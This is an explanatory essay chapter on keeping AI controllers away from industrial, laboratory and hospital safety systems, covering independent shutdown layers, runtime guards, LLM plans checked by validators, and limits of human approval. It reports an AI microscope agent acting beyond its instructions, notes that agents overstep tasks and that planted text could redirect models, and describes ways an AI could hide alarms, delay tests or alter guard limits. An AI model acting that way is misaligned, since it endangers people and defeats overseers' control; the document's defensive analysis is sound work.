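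But the attackers' software had bugs. In August several safety controllers detected an anomaly and shut the plant down, and the resulting investigation uncovered the attack. Infosec Institute's *Triton Malware Hits Critical Infrastructure in Saudi Arabia* reports that FireEye had only "moderate confidence" that the attackers were developing a way to cause physical damage and had shut the plant down by accident.

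The fail-safe design deserves credit for stopping the plant when the controllers detected a fault in themselves. But they had detected the side effects of faulty code. Better-written code might have left the plant running normally with a shutdown system that would not work, and the staff might have learned of it only in an emergency.

The safety controllers also had a physical key switch that could keep harmful code out. According to a US government advisory reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE, Triton needed access to the safety network and a key left in the "PROGRAM" position, which lets engineers load new software. Turning the key back afterwards would not have stopped the malicious code, because once in place it could run in any key position, including "RUN", according to a government analysis quoted by Chemical Facility Security News (2018).

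Triton is weak evidence of how likely an AI controller is to attack a shutdown system, because no AI took part and the attackers had a state's resources. But it is strong evidence that network access can defeat an independent safety layer. The plant's layer might have been expected to fail 1 time in 100 or less, but anyone who could reach the engineering workstation could make it certain to fail. The manufacturer released a corrected version of the controller in June 2018, but the FBI warned in 2022 that older versions were still in use and that the group was still active. Frontier AI models have also met all the attack objectives that the consulting firm Booz Allen set for them on an isolated industrial testbed, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*.

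### What independence requires

The shutdown system needs its own sensors. If the reactor's only thermometer reads 20 °C too low, the AI controller overheats the mixture and the shutdown system doesn't detect it. The shutdown system also needs its own valve, because neither system can close a feed valve that has jammed open. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* notes that sensors and final elements usually contribute most to the failure rate of a control system, so sharing the thermometer is a poor way to save money, even if the plant buys a separate safety computer.

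The logic has to be separate too. The British guidance allows two functions to share a control computer under strict conditions, but it warns analysts not to underestimate how often both will fail together. Some companies count only one of them as protection. That stricter rule seems right for an AI controller, since anything that can rewrite one program on a computer can often rewrite the other.

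Separate equipment protects little if the AI can send it instructions, so the AI should have no permission to change a safety limit, reset a shutdown, switch a safety function off for maintenance or otherwise write to the safety system. The protection must also cover indirect routes. An AI that helps engineers write the shutdown logic can introduce an error they miss, and one that schedules maintenance can weaken the shutdown system without ever connecting to it. By the formula for testing, postponing a yearly test until the fifth year raises the chance of failure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20, and each postponement might look reasonable to a busy manager. Staff should therefore set the test dates and safety limits themselves. CISA and its partner agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

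A physical key switch enforces the ban on changes if the controller's hardware follows the key's setting and staff don't leave the key in the wrong position for convenience. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends removing and securing the key, and showing operators an alarm whenever the switch is in program mode. At a plant with an AI controller, that alarm should have its own wiring and lamp, because the AI may be able to hide an alarm on the ordinary display.

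The AI may still have good reasons to read the safety system's measurements, for example to spot a drifting sensor, and a one-way data link allows this. In a common design, a light source on the safety side sends data along an optical fibre to a detector on the other side. The detector cannot emit light and there is no return fibre, so software on the receiving side cannot send anything back, even if it has found passwords. The sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so it has to repeat important data, and the receiver has to detect gaps.

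The FBI recommends a one-way link for programs that need data from a safety system, along with an isolated network, locked cabinets and engineering workstations that connect to nothing else. The cabinets need locks because a one-way link does not stop a contractor from plugging in an infected laptop. The link also can't protect the ordinary controls from an AI that operates them, since the AI's commands have to reach the equipment. For those controls, the operator needs a way to disconnect the AI and return to conventional automation or manual control, as CISA advises.

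Mechanical relief is the hardest layer for software to reach. The reactor's relief valve has no network address, and the pressure that makes it necessary also opens it. Foord and colleagues report that relief valves usually qualify as reducing the risk a hundredfold. If the AI feeds the alarms and starts the event once in ten years, but can't reach the shutdown system or the relief valve, the accident rate is

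1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/100,000 per year

This is the original figure, with no reduction for the AI's good behaviour or the operator's alertness. But engineers have to size the relief valve for this accident, because a runaway reaction can generate gas faster than a small valve can release it. They also have to check that the pipe below it contains no motorised valve that the AI can close, because the AI could use it to disable the relief valve.

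A hospital can apply the same rules to its boiler on a smaller scale. A relief valve and a separate high-temperature switch wired directly to the burner protect people whatever the building management system does.

### What separation costs

Separate sensors, valves and computers cost money, and staff must test them for as long as the plant runs. The cost rises steeply from SIL 2 upwards, according to Foord and colleagues, because the plant needs duplicate equipment and more frequent tests. If a company wants an AI controller to cut its steam use by 10%, new safety equipment may use up much of the saving. But most large plants already have a shutdown system, and keeping the AI away from it is far cheaper than building one.

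A shutdown system also sometimes stops a healthy plant. A false shutdown loses production and can itself be dangerous. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* gives the example of a vessel that separates gas from liquid. If the liquid level falls too low, gas can escape through the liquid outlet, so a safety function closes that outlet. If the function closes it by mistake, the liquid rises until it enters the gas pipe, so the vessel needs a second safety function to protect against a high level.

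Plants reduce false shutdowns by requiring more than one sensor to detect a problem, an arrangement called voting. If a plant has three thermometers and shuts down when any two read too high, one faulty thermometer can't shut down a safe plant or keep an overheating plant running. If each thermometer reads falsely high 1 time in 1,000, independently of the others, two or more do so at once only about 3 times in a million. Voting requires more equipment, and this figure no longer holds if one cause, such as a bad calibration, affects all three thermometers.

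False shutdowns can also lead staff to weaken the protection. A crew that has restarted the plant three times in a month may be tempted to raise the shutdown limit or switch the protection off. An AI controller could make this worse by running the plant close to its limits, where savings are often greatest but small disturbances set off the shutdown. Operators can leave a margin between the AI's permitted range and the shutdown limit, though this gives up part of the saving.

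A shutdown cannot guard against some hazards because stopping the equipment is itself unsafe. This is true of a noradrenaline infusion and of the ventilation in an isolation room with an infectious patient. Other protections act only after the harm has begun. A gas detector at a fuel depot can close a valve, but the vapour already released may reach a spark before it disperses.

The engineers also have to think of a hazard before they can set a limit for it. A shutdown system that monitors temperature and pressure won't react if an AI opens a drain valve while a technician is working underneath, because both readings stay normal. The command is dangerous only because of where the technician is standing, so a safeguard would have to check that nobody is under the valve before it opens.

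## Checking each command before it is carried out: laboratories and AI agents

Opening a drain valve is dangerous when a technician is underneath it, so a safeguard needs to consider the situation as well as the command. A runtime guard can do this. It is a simple, checkable program that examines each command before the equipment carries it out, and it can block the command or replace it with a safer one. A guard can block a command that would push a reading past its limit, whereas a shutdown system acts only after the limit is crossed. But a guard needs more information about the plant, and because it is usually software, engineers have to work harder to keep an AI system from gaining access to it.

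### A trusted controller in reserve

The best-known design is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a complex controller that performs well but comes with no guarantees, a simple controller that performs less well but is designed to keep the equipment safe, and a decision module that chooses between them. The module normally passes on the complex controller's commands. If a command could lead to danger, the module switches to the simple controller, and it can switch back once the equipment is safe and stable.

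The complex controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 fighter over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a guard called Auto GCAS detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The guard worked without any information about why the aircraft was diving, so the same design suits an AI controller that might not be acting in good faith.

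A guard also makes retraining less of a problem. A learned controller that changes every day never builds up a long operating record, but engineers don't have to verify the guard again after each change, because its rules don't depend on how the controller works. Hobbs and colleagues add that a guard should increase confidence in a system, but that some confidence in the controller itself is still needed.

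The switching rule has to take future states into account, because equipment can be within its limits when it is already too late to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. The decision module must therefore switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the equipment within its limits.

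### Acting at 74 °C to stay below 80 °C

Suppose a laboratory vessel must stay below 80 °C. Its heater can raise the temperature by 2 °C a minute, and heating continues for 3 minutes after the guard switches it off. The temperature can rise by another 6 °C in that time, so the guard must act no later than

80 − 2 × 3 = 74 °C

According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), designers commonly calculate the margin from the fastest possible change and the length of a time step. If the guard reads the thermometer only once a minute, it may detect that the vessel has passed the threshold almost a minute late, so it has to act at 72 °C instead.

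The calculation is only as accurate as the numbers it uses. The table shows how a guard set to 74 °C performs when one of those numbers is wrong and the AI keeps the heater on full.

| What is wrong | True temperature when the guard acts | Highest temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74 °C | 80 °C |
| Thermometer reads 5 °C too low | 79 °C | 85 °C |
| Heating takes 5 minutes to stop, not 3 | 74 °C | 84 °C |
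| Both | 79 °C | 89 °C |
| Thermometer has stuck at 70 °C | The guard never acts | The guard sets no limit |

A designer can allow for errors whose size is known. If the thermometer may read up to *e* degrees too low, the temperature can rise by *r* degrees a minute, heating takes up to *d* minutes to stop and the guard checks every *s* minutes, it should act at

80 − *e* − *r* × (*d* + *s*)

With *e* = 2, *r* = 2, *d* = 5 and *s* = 1, the threshold falls to 66 °C. This makes the vessel much safer, but a process that works best at 70 °C can't run. Staff who need 70 °C would have a reason to raise the threshold or turn the guard off. Because of this danger, the designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot thought a single false recovery would lead pilots to switch the system off.

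No margin protects against a stuck thermometer. In Simplex, both controllers usually receive the same sensor data, as *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes, so one false reading can mislead both the AI and the guard. A second thermometer helps, as does a program that checks for missing or implausible readings. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if a system it relies on has failed, because with a faulty navigation system it might fly the aircraft into the ground. A conscious pilot can still fly the aircraft, but an unattended vessel has no one to take over, so the better response to a failed thermometer is usually to turn off the heat.

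The guard can also stop running. The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, according to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017). If an operating system crash stops the decision module or the simple controller, that protection is lost. An AI with access to the guard's settings could also remove the protection by raising the temperature limit from 74 to 90. A vessel that could injure someone therefore still needs a hardware shutdown with its own thermometer.

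### A limit that tightens gradually

The guard on the vessel is abrupt, allowing full heat at 73.9 °C and none at 74 °C. A control barrier function allows a gentler intervention. It is a formula, *h*(*x*), that gives the safety margin when the equipment is in state *x*. The margin is negative when the equipment is unsafe and positive or zero otherwise. For the vessel, it could be the number of degrees left, 80 − *T*.

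The guard then permits only commands that satisfy a condition on how fast the margin changes. In the form that *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses, the condition is

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α* *h*(*x*)

In words, the safety margin may shrink no faster than *α* times what is left of it. With 20 degrees left the temperature may rise fairly quickly, with 2 degrees left it may rise only a tenth as fast, and with none left it may not rise at all. If the condition always holds, the margin at time *t* is at least

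*h*(0) × e^(−*αt*)

which gets smaller and smaller but never reaches zero. A vessel that starts on the safe side of the limit therefore stays there.

Suppose for now that the heater responds at once and *α* is 0.1 per minute. The temperature may then rise by at most 0.1 × (80 − *T*) degrees a minute. At 50 °C the limit is 3 °C a minute, which is more than the heater can produce, so the guard has no effect. It starts to matter at 60 °C, where the limit is 2 °C a minute. The limit falls to 1 °C a minute at 70 °C and 0.1 °C a minute at 79 °C. If the AI commands a rise of 2 °C a minute at 70 °C, the guard reduces it to 1 °C a minute, the nearest permitted command. Such filters are usually designed to change commands as little as necessary, according to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026).

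The designer chooses *α*. A smaller value makes the guard intervene earlier and more gently. At 0.05, for example, the guard would start to limit the heater at 40 °C.

The real heater takes 3 minutes to respond, so a margin based only on the current temperature is too large. The designer can subtract the 6 °C of warming that may still be to come and use 74 − *T* instead. With *α* at 0.1, the guard then starts to limit the heater at 54 °C. If the designer underestimates the delay, this guard fails, just as the switch does.

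The mathematics also requires that some available command can always satisfy the condition. An electric heater meets this requirement because it can be switched off, but a reaction that produces its own heat may not. If the mixture at 78 °C warms by 1 °C a minute with the cooling fully on, every command breaks the rule, and the guard should have acted much earlier. *Control Barrier Functions*, a 2019 overview, gives the central result that a system can be kept safe if a valid barrier function exists. Finding one is generally difficult, as *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes, so an engineer can't assume that any sensible-looking margin will work.

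### Language models that propose and validators that decide

Keeping a temperature below a limit is a narrow task, but when a pump fails mid-batch, somebody has to work out a new route for the liquid. A simple backup controller may only be able to stop the plant. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) tested a six-step design in which language models propose the recovery and separate software decides whether to use it.

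1. Monitoring software compares the plant's readings with normal operation and reports a fault. This part is not a language model.
2. A language model reads a structured description of the plant and chooses a route from the faulty state to one in which the plant can keep working.
3. Another language model turns the route into commands, such as which valves to open or what temperature to aim for.
4. A simulation tries these commands on a digital twin, a software model of the plant with the same fault.
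5. A validator checks the result against fixed rules, including interlocks, operating limits and a maximum recovery time.
6. If the plan passes, the plant carries it out. If it fails, the software tells the language models which check it failed, and they try again.

If no plan passes within the allowed attempts or time, an engineered fallback takes over. The language models never send commands directly to the plant.

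The researchers tested the design on two simulated plants with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, two small and now old models from OpenAI. The first plant, based on a real laboratory unit, had four tanks, a main pump and a bypass pump. The second was a stirred reactor with a cooling jacket, in which the models could change the setpoints for temperature, liquid level and inflow. Each model faced each fault ten times.

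| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing plant, five faults | 50 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| Reactor, dirt slows the cooling | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor, weak outlet pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor, cooling valve stuck nearly shut | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

These figures for the mixing plant are sums across the separate faults. The published totals are 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, which would match if the totals also include ten runs without a fault.

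The validator often rejected the models' proposals. On the mixing plant, GPT-4o-mini failed nine times, and new attempts rescued 80% of the runs that needed a correction, which implies that about 45 runs had at least one rejected proposal. GPT-4.1-mini needed no corrections there, but with the reactor's cooling valve stuck, it typically needed about two before a plan passed. On that fault, GPT-4o-mini succeeded four times, always at the first attempt, and feedback rescued none of the runs that needed a retry.

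In the reactor tests, a fixed fallback policy took over after five unsuccessful retries. The researchers counted those runs as failures of the language model, even though the reactor might have kept running. A guard is meant to keep such failures from becoming accidents, so the success rates measure usefulness more than safety.

These tests could not measure how often the validator approves a plan that would harm a real plant, which is the important number for safety. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, explain that the simulated reactor in their released software also serves as the digital twin, so the simulated plant behaves as the validator predicts. A real reactor has worn valves and dirty pipes, so a plan that peaks at 79 °C in the simulation might peak at 83 °C in the vessel.

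The validator also depends on the monitoring software identifying the fault correctly, and on someone having modelled that fault in advance. If the software reports a pump failure when a valve has jammed, the simulation tests the plan against the wrong fault. The validator is weakest on unfamiliar faults, where a language model's flexibility would be most useful.

A faster kind of validator checks the plan against a map of the plant instead of running a simulation. It can catch a valve that does not exist or a step that the plant's logic forbids. But it would approve a lower temperature setpoint even if the cooling valve was already fully open and the reactor could not get any cooler. The tutorial recommends the map for choosing routes and a simulation for changing setpoints. Simulation takes longer, and a full run on the reactor took about 50 seconds on average. A vessel that heats by 2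 °C a minute gains about 1.7 °C in that time, so the designer has to add the validator's delay to the margin.

The tutorial also warns that outsiders could plant instructions in the text that the models read. A good validator limits the damage because it applies the same rules to a plan whatever prompted it, but the validator needs protection too. *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division of labour for defending network gateways, and its guarantees assume that nobody tampers with the checking software or its list of permitted actions.

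With the main pump failing, GPT-4o-mini correctly switched to the bypass, but often started the main pump as well. It never left out a pump or valve that the mixing plant needed, and all of its wrong commands there were extra ones. Some language models have made the same kind of error on real equipment.

### A microscope that did more than it was told

An atomic force microscope probes a surface with a tiny tip on a flexible arm called a cantilever. Pressing too hard can ruin the tip or the sample. In *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) let language models operate such a microscope by writing short programs for its control software. They set 100 tasks and ran each three times. GPT-4o had the highest success rate, at 65%, and GPT-3.5's was about 33%.

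In one task, a user asked the agent only to change the cantilever type in the software. The agent did so, then moved the tip towards the surface and started a scan. It reported all three actions openly. It may have continued because its standing instructions listed setting the parameters, approaching the surface and scanning as the steps for capturing an image. But the same instructions allowed it to approach the surface only "if directed to do so".

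Mandal and colleagues call this behaviour "sleepwalking" and saw it in more than one model. They classify 15% of GPT-4o's results as departures from instructions, but the frequency is uncertain because their error categories for that model add up to 38.3%, not the stated total of 29%. The models date from 2024, and newer ones probably operate a microscope better, but AISI's agents still overstepped with 2026 models.

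A limit on tip speed or force would not have caught the error, because both extra commands were normal. A guard could catch it if each task came with a list of permitted commands. For this task the list would contain only the cantilever setting, so the guard would block the approach and the scan. A person or a fixed program would have to write the list, since an agent that writes its own permissions can add any command to them.

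The researchers chose a weaker protection. They removed the documentation for critical operations, such as laser alignment, from the material the agent could look up, and told it not to write new code. These measures make a dangerous command less likely, but the microscope's software would still accept one. The team considered having a person review risky actions, but decided against it because waiting for approval would slow the experiments.

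### Harmless commands in a harmful order

An automated chemistry laboratory is harder to guard than a microscope. Suppose a robot flushes one instrument with bleach and another with acid, and both drain into the same waste bottle. Either liquid alone is safe in the bottle, but together they release chlorine, a poisonous gas. A guard that checks only volumes and temperatures would approve each of these commands.

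If the robot has 20 commands and a procedure takes 10 steps, there are 20¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 10 trillion, which is too many to check in advance. Instead, the guard can keep a record of what each container holds and check every new command against it. In barrier-function terms, the state *x* must include the contents of the waste bottle as well as its temperature. The guard then blocks a command to drain acid into a bottle that contains bleach.

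This check needs a list of chemicals that must not be mixed. A laboratory with 200 chemicals has 19,900 possible pairs, which chemists could work through with the help of published tables. But there are about 1.3 million combinations of three, and the result can also depend on concentration, temperature and the order of mixing. A list of forbidden combinations will therefore have gaps. It is safer to list the combinations that a chemist has approved and refuse everything else.

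The record can also be wrong. If a student empties a beaker into the waste bottle by hand and doesn't log it, the guard checks the next command against false information, just as it would with a stuck thermometer. It has to stop a dangerous combination before the chemicals mix, because no later command can separate them and it may then be too late to prevent an accident.

A similar problem can arise between two AI systems that control a fume hood, a ventilated cabinet that draws vapour away from the person working at it, and the robot that works inside it. Suppose one AI saves energy by slowing the hood's fan at night, which its guard permits when the hood is empty and closed. Another AI then tells the robot to open a bottle of solvent inside the hood, which its own guard permits because the bottle is in a hood. Vapour leaks into the room although both guards worked as designed. An interlock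 can prevent this by keeping the bottle shut until a sensor in the hood detects enough airflow.

Stopping is not always a safe response either. If a robot stops stirring halfway through a reaction, the ingredients may settle into layers and react all at once when somebody restarts the stirrer. The trusted controller in a Simplex design therefore needs different fallbacks for different stages of an experiment, and a chemist has to work out each one.

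A language model that knows a lot of chemistry may still make these mistakes. In *Benchmarking large language models on safety risks in scientific laboratories* (2026), Yujun Zhou and colleagues tested 19 models on laboratory safety. The best answered more than 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 70% when asked to identify the hazards in realistic laboratory situations. Newer models may well score higher, but even a perfect score would be weak evidence of how well a model would run a laboratory, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had led earlier tests of materials knowledge and still did much worse than GPT-4o at operating the microscope.

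### Limits that somebody can write down and measure

A guard can guarantee that the vessel stays below 80 °C whatever the AI commands, even if an outsider has taken over the AI. This holds if the rule is correct, the readings and delays stay within the errors the designer allowed for, the equipment can always follow the rule, and nobody can alter the guard. An engineer can test each condition without knowing how the AI works. The same approach works for other laboratory hazards if somebody can state a rule and measure whether the equipment is following it.

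| Hazard | Rule for the guard | What it has to measure | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overheating | Limit the heater as the vessel nears 80 °C | Temperature | The probe slips out of the liquid |
| Incompatible chemicals | Allow only approved combinations in a container | The contents of every container | Someone mislabels a bottle |
| Vapour | Open bottles only if the hood has enough airflow | Airflow in the hood | A large instrument blocks the air inside the hood |
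| Unrequested actions | Allow only the commands listed for the task | The task and each command | The list is too broad |

Some dangers don't fit into such a table. The rule "Do not make anything toxic" is hard to enforce, because the guard would have to predict the product of every reaction. "Do not endanger the cleaner" depends on where the cleaner is, and a laboratory may have no sensor for that. A guard also can't determine whether an experiment is worth doing, or whether an agent is using permitted commands for a purpose its operator would reject.

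Research makes the problem worse, since chemists often want to try untested combinations. A guard that allows only approved combinations would block much of that work, and one that allows unknown combinations can't guarantee that they are safe. A laboratory can reduce the possible harm by limiting the quantity, much as a small reservoir limits the dose from a pump. A few milligrams of an unexpectedly explosive product may crack a vial, but a few hundred grams could kill someone. A chemist should examine the results of the small batch before the robot makes a larger one.

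## What a human supervisor can and cannot catch

A chemist who examines a small batch before the robot makes a larger one supplies a judgement that no guard can. Many plans for AI control rely on people in this way, but the argument's fifth premise is that human supervision works only under conditions that designers must build in. Much of the evidence comes from control rooms and predates modern AI, though researchers have recently begun to measure how people respond when AI agents ask them for permission.

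### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop approves commands before they take effect, whereas a human on the loop can only intervene afterwards. The difference matters most when the person does nothing. Suppose an AI system proposes to cut the airflow in an isolation room from twelve air changes an hour to two while a night engineer is busy elsewhere. The airflow stays at twelve if the engineer is in the loop, but drops to two if the engineer is only on the loop.

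Waiting for approval can be more dangerous than acting without it. If a noradrenaline infusion stops and the AI asks to start the spare pump, an approver who doesn't answer puts the patient in danger. An approver can also approve a request without reviewing it, and the hospital's records will then show a check that didn't happen.

In either arrangement, the engineer can stop a harmful command only if she has five things.

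| What the engineer needs | How she could lack it in the isolation room |
|---|---|
| Enough time | Someone is standing at the door when the pressure reverses |
| Information that doesn't come only from the AI | The only pressure reading she sees is in the AI's report |
| The skill to judge | She has never run the fans by hand and doesn't know what normal readings look like |
| Authority to refuse | Her manager treats every refusal as a delay to explain |
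| A working manual control | The "manual" switch sends a request to the AI |

Supervision can fail if any one of these five is missing. If each is in place on nine nights out of ten, independently of the others, all five are in place on only about 59% of nights (0.9⁵).

### How good automation weakens its supervisor

Designers automate the tasks they can and leave operators with the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that both tasks become harder when the automation works well.

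Watching an automated system is hard because little happens. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch on a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. If dirt slowly blocks a reactor's cooling pipe, the controller keeps the temperature level by opening the valve a little further each day, until the valve is fully open and no cooling is left in reserve.

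Taking over from an automated system is harder because skills fade without practice. A practised operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while one who is out of practice overshoots and has to adjust again. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this, and something has probably already gone wrong, so the job needs more skill than usual.

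If the owner installed a computer because it decides faster and better than the operators, they can't verify its decisions as it makes them. They can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task".

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument that draws on other people's experiments, so it doesn't estimate how much skill a modern operator loses. But its argument closely fits the distillation column in Japan. The controller ran the column for 35 days with almost no intervention, which was a good result, but operators who used to set the valves by hand got no practice during that time. Bainbridge warned that early automated plants were relying on such skills, which later operators would never acquire.

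### 275 alarms in eleven minutes

Plants use alarms because people can't watch for rare faults. Alarms can fail when there are too many of them, as happened before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. Liquid was flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, but the control system showed the valve as open. In the last eleven minutes before the explosion, the two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, an average of one every 2.4 seconds.

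*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the safety regulator HSE, concludes that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. The control-room screens gave no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The operators had too little time for each alarm and a vital piece of information was wrong, so at least two of the five conditions were missing.

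Alarm floods occur because one fault can push dozens of readings past their limits, and each reading has its own alarm. If an operator needs 30 seconds to understand and act on an alarm, she can handle 22 in eleven minutes, or 8% of the alarms at Milford Haven. Software that groups and ranks alarms could help a great deal. But if the AI that runs the plant does the ranking, the operators again depend on it for their information. The few alarms that require an immediate shutdown should therefore bypass the AI.

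The Milford Haven case is a warning to designers who plan to supervise an AI controller by adding an alarm for everything it might do wrong, even though no AI was involved there.

### When the machine has already suggested an answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes the clearest experiment. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

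| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The review cautions against applying the figures to ordinary practice, because the study did not use a real product and the researchers chose the error rate. Still, nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, which gave the radiologists an unusually good chance to become suspicious.

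*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports a similar pattern in a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. Automation bias also grows as the advice becomes harder to check. An engineer can check a request to open one valve by looking at the valve, but she can hardly check a night's schedule of setpoints that a learned controller calculated from 50 readings. Explanations from the AI don't consistently reduce the bias, and they sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer.

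The people who gain most from AI advice may be the least able to reject it when it is wrong. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain. A hospital that staffs its nights with junior physicians because an AI supports them should expect them to miss more of the AI's mistakes than specialists would.

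### Approving without reading

Most of the evidence about approval comes from programmers who use AI agents, because many of these agents ask before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

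That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because if only one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%. A better test is whether people refuse the harmful ones. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. These rates may be lower than in real use, because the testers had none of their own work at risk and Anthropic published the results to justify replacing permission requests with an automated check. But neither of these reasons easily explains why the refusal rate fell within a session.

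Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle an agent's requests for approval. Of the 107 who answered, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own care in surveys like this. One interviewee said that careful review defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

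Users can also switch off an agent's requests for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticises commercial agents for forcing users to choose between a stream of requests and an automated reviewer they can barely control.

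Supervisors can catch more unsafe actions when approval requests give them more context. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied actions that look harmless unless the earlier steps are considered, such as sending an approved recipient a file that the agent has filled with forbidden data. A laboratory equivalent is draining acid into a bottle that already holds bleach. With an ordinary request, volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe actions. When the request also showed the user's original restriction and explained what the action would do given the earlier steps, they approved 24.2%, but took about 33 seconds per decision instead of 16.

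Most of that improvement came from showing more facts. A plain log of the same facts brought unsafe approvals down to 32.5%. With 20 people in each group, the further drop to 24.2% could be due to chance. Neither version did well when the danger depended on a chain of steps, and volunteers approved 7 of 30 such unsafe actions with each.

### One harmful command every 17 shifts

These results matter for a hospital because approval is a filter with a measurable leak. If an AI system makes *n* requests a shift, a fraction *p* of them are harmful and staff catch a fraction *c* of those, the number of harmful commands that pass each shift is

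*n* × *p* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose the AI makes 200 requests in an eight-hour shift, one in 1,000 would injure someone, and staff catch 70% of the harmful ones. Then

200 × 1/1,000 × 0.3 = 0.06

harmful commands pass per shift, or one about every 17 shifts. With three shifts a day, that is one every six days.

The assumed catch rate is generous. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task. Participants who had to approve or reject each action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. The table repeats the calculation with the measured rates.

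| Source of the catch rate | Harmful requests caught | One passes every |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 5 shifts |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more requests | about 5% | 5.3 shifts |
| Anthropic, all testers | 13.6% | 5.8 shifts |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary request | 45% | 9 shifts |
| Yan, approval of every action | 59.6% | 12 shifts |
| Assumption in the example | 70% | 17 shifts |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequences shown | 75.8% | 21 shifts |

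None of these studies involved physical equipment. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, but hospital staff in the example would see a harmful one only once every five shifts, which is likely to make them less watchful. Some of Yan's cases were also debatable. In one, most participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but few people would mind.

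Now suppose the hospital sends staff only the commands that could cause irreversible harm to review, say 10 of the 200, and limits the other 190 so tightly that they can't injure anyone. The result depends on how many of the harmful commands were originally in each group.

| Where the harmful commands were | Staff still catch 70% | Staff catch 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all 200 | One passes every 333 shifts | Every 2,000 shifts |
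| All among the ten | Every 17 shifts | Every 100 shifts |

The second row is the safer assumption, because a designer would put commands that do permanent harm among the ten. In that row, sending fewer requests helps only if people also catch more.

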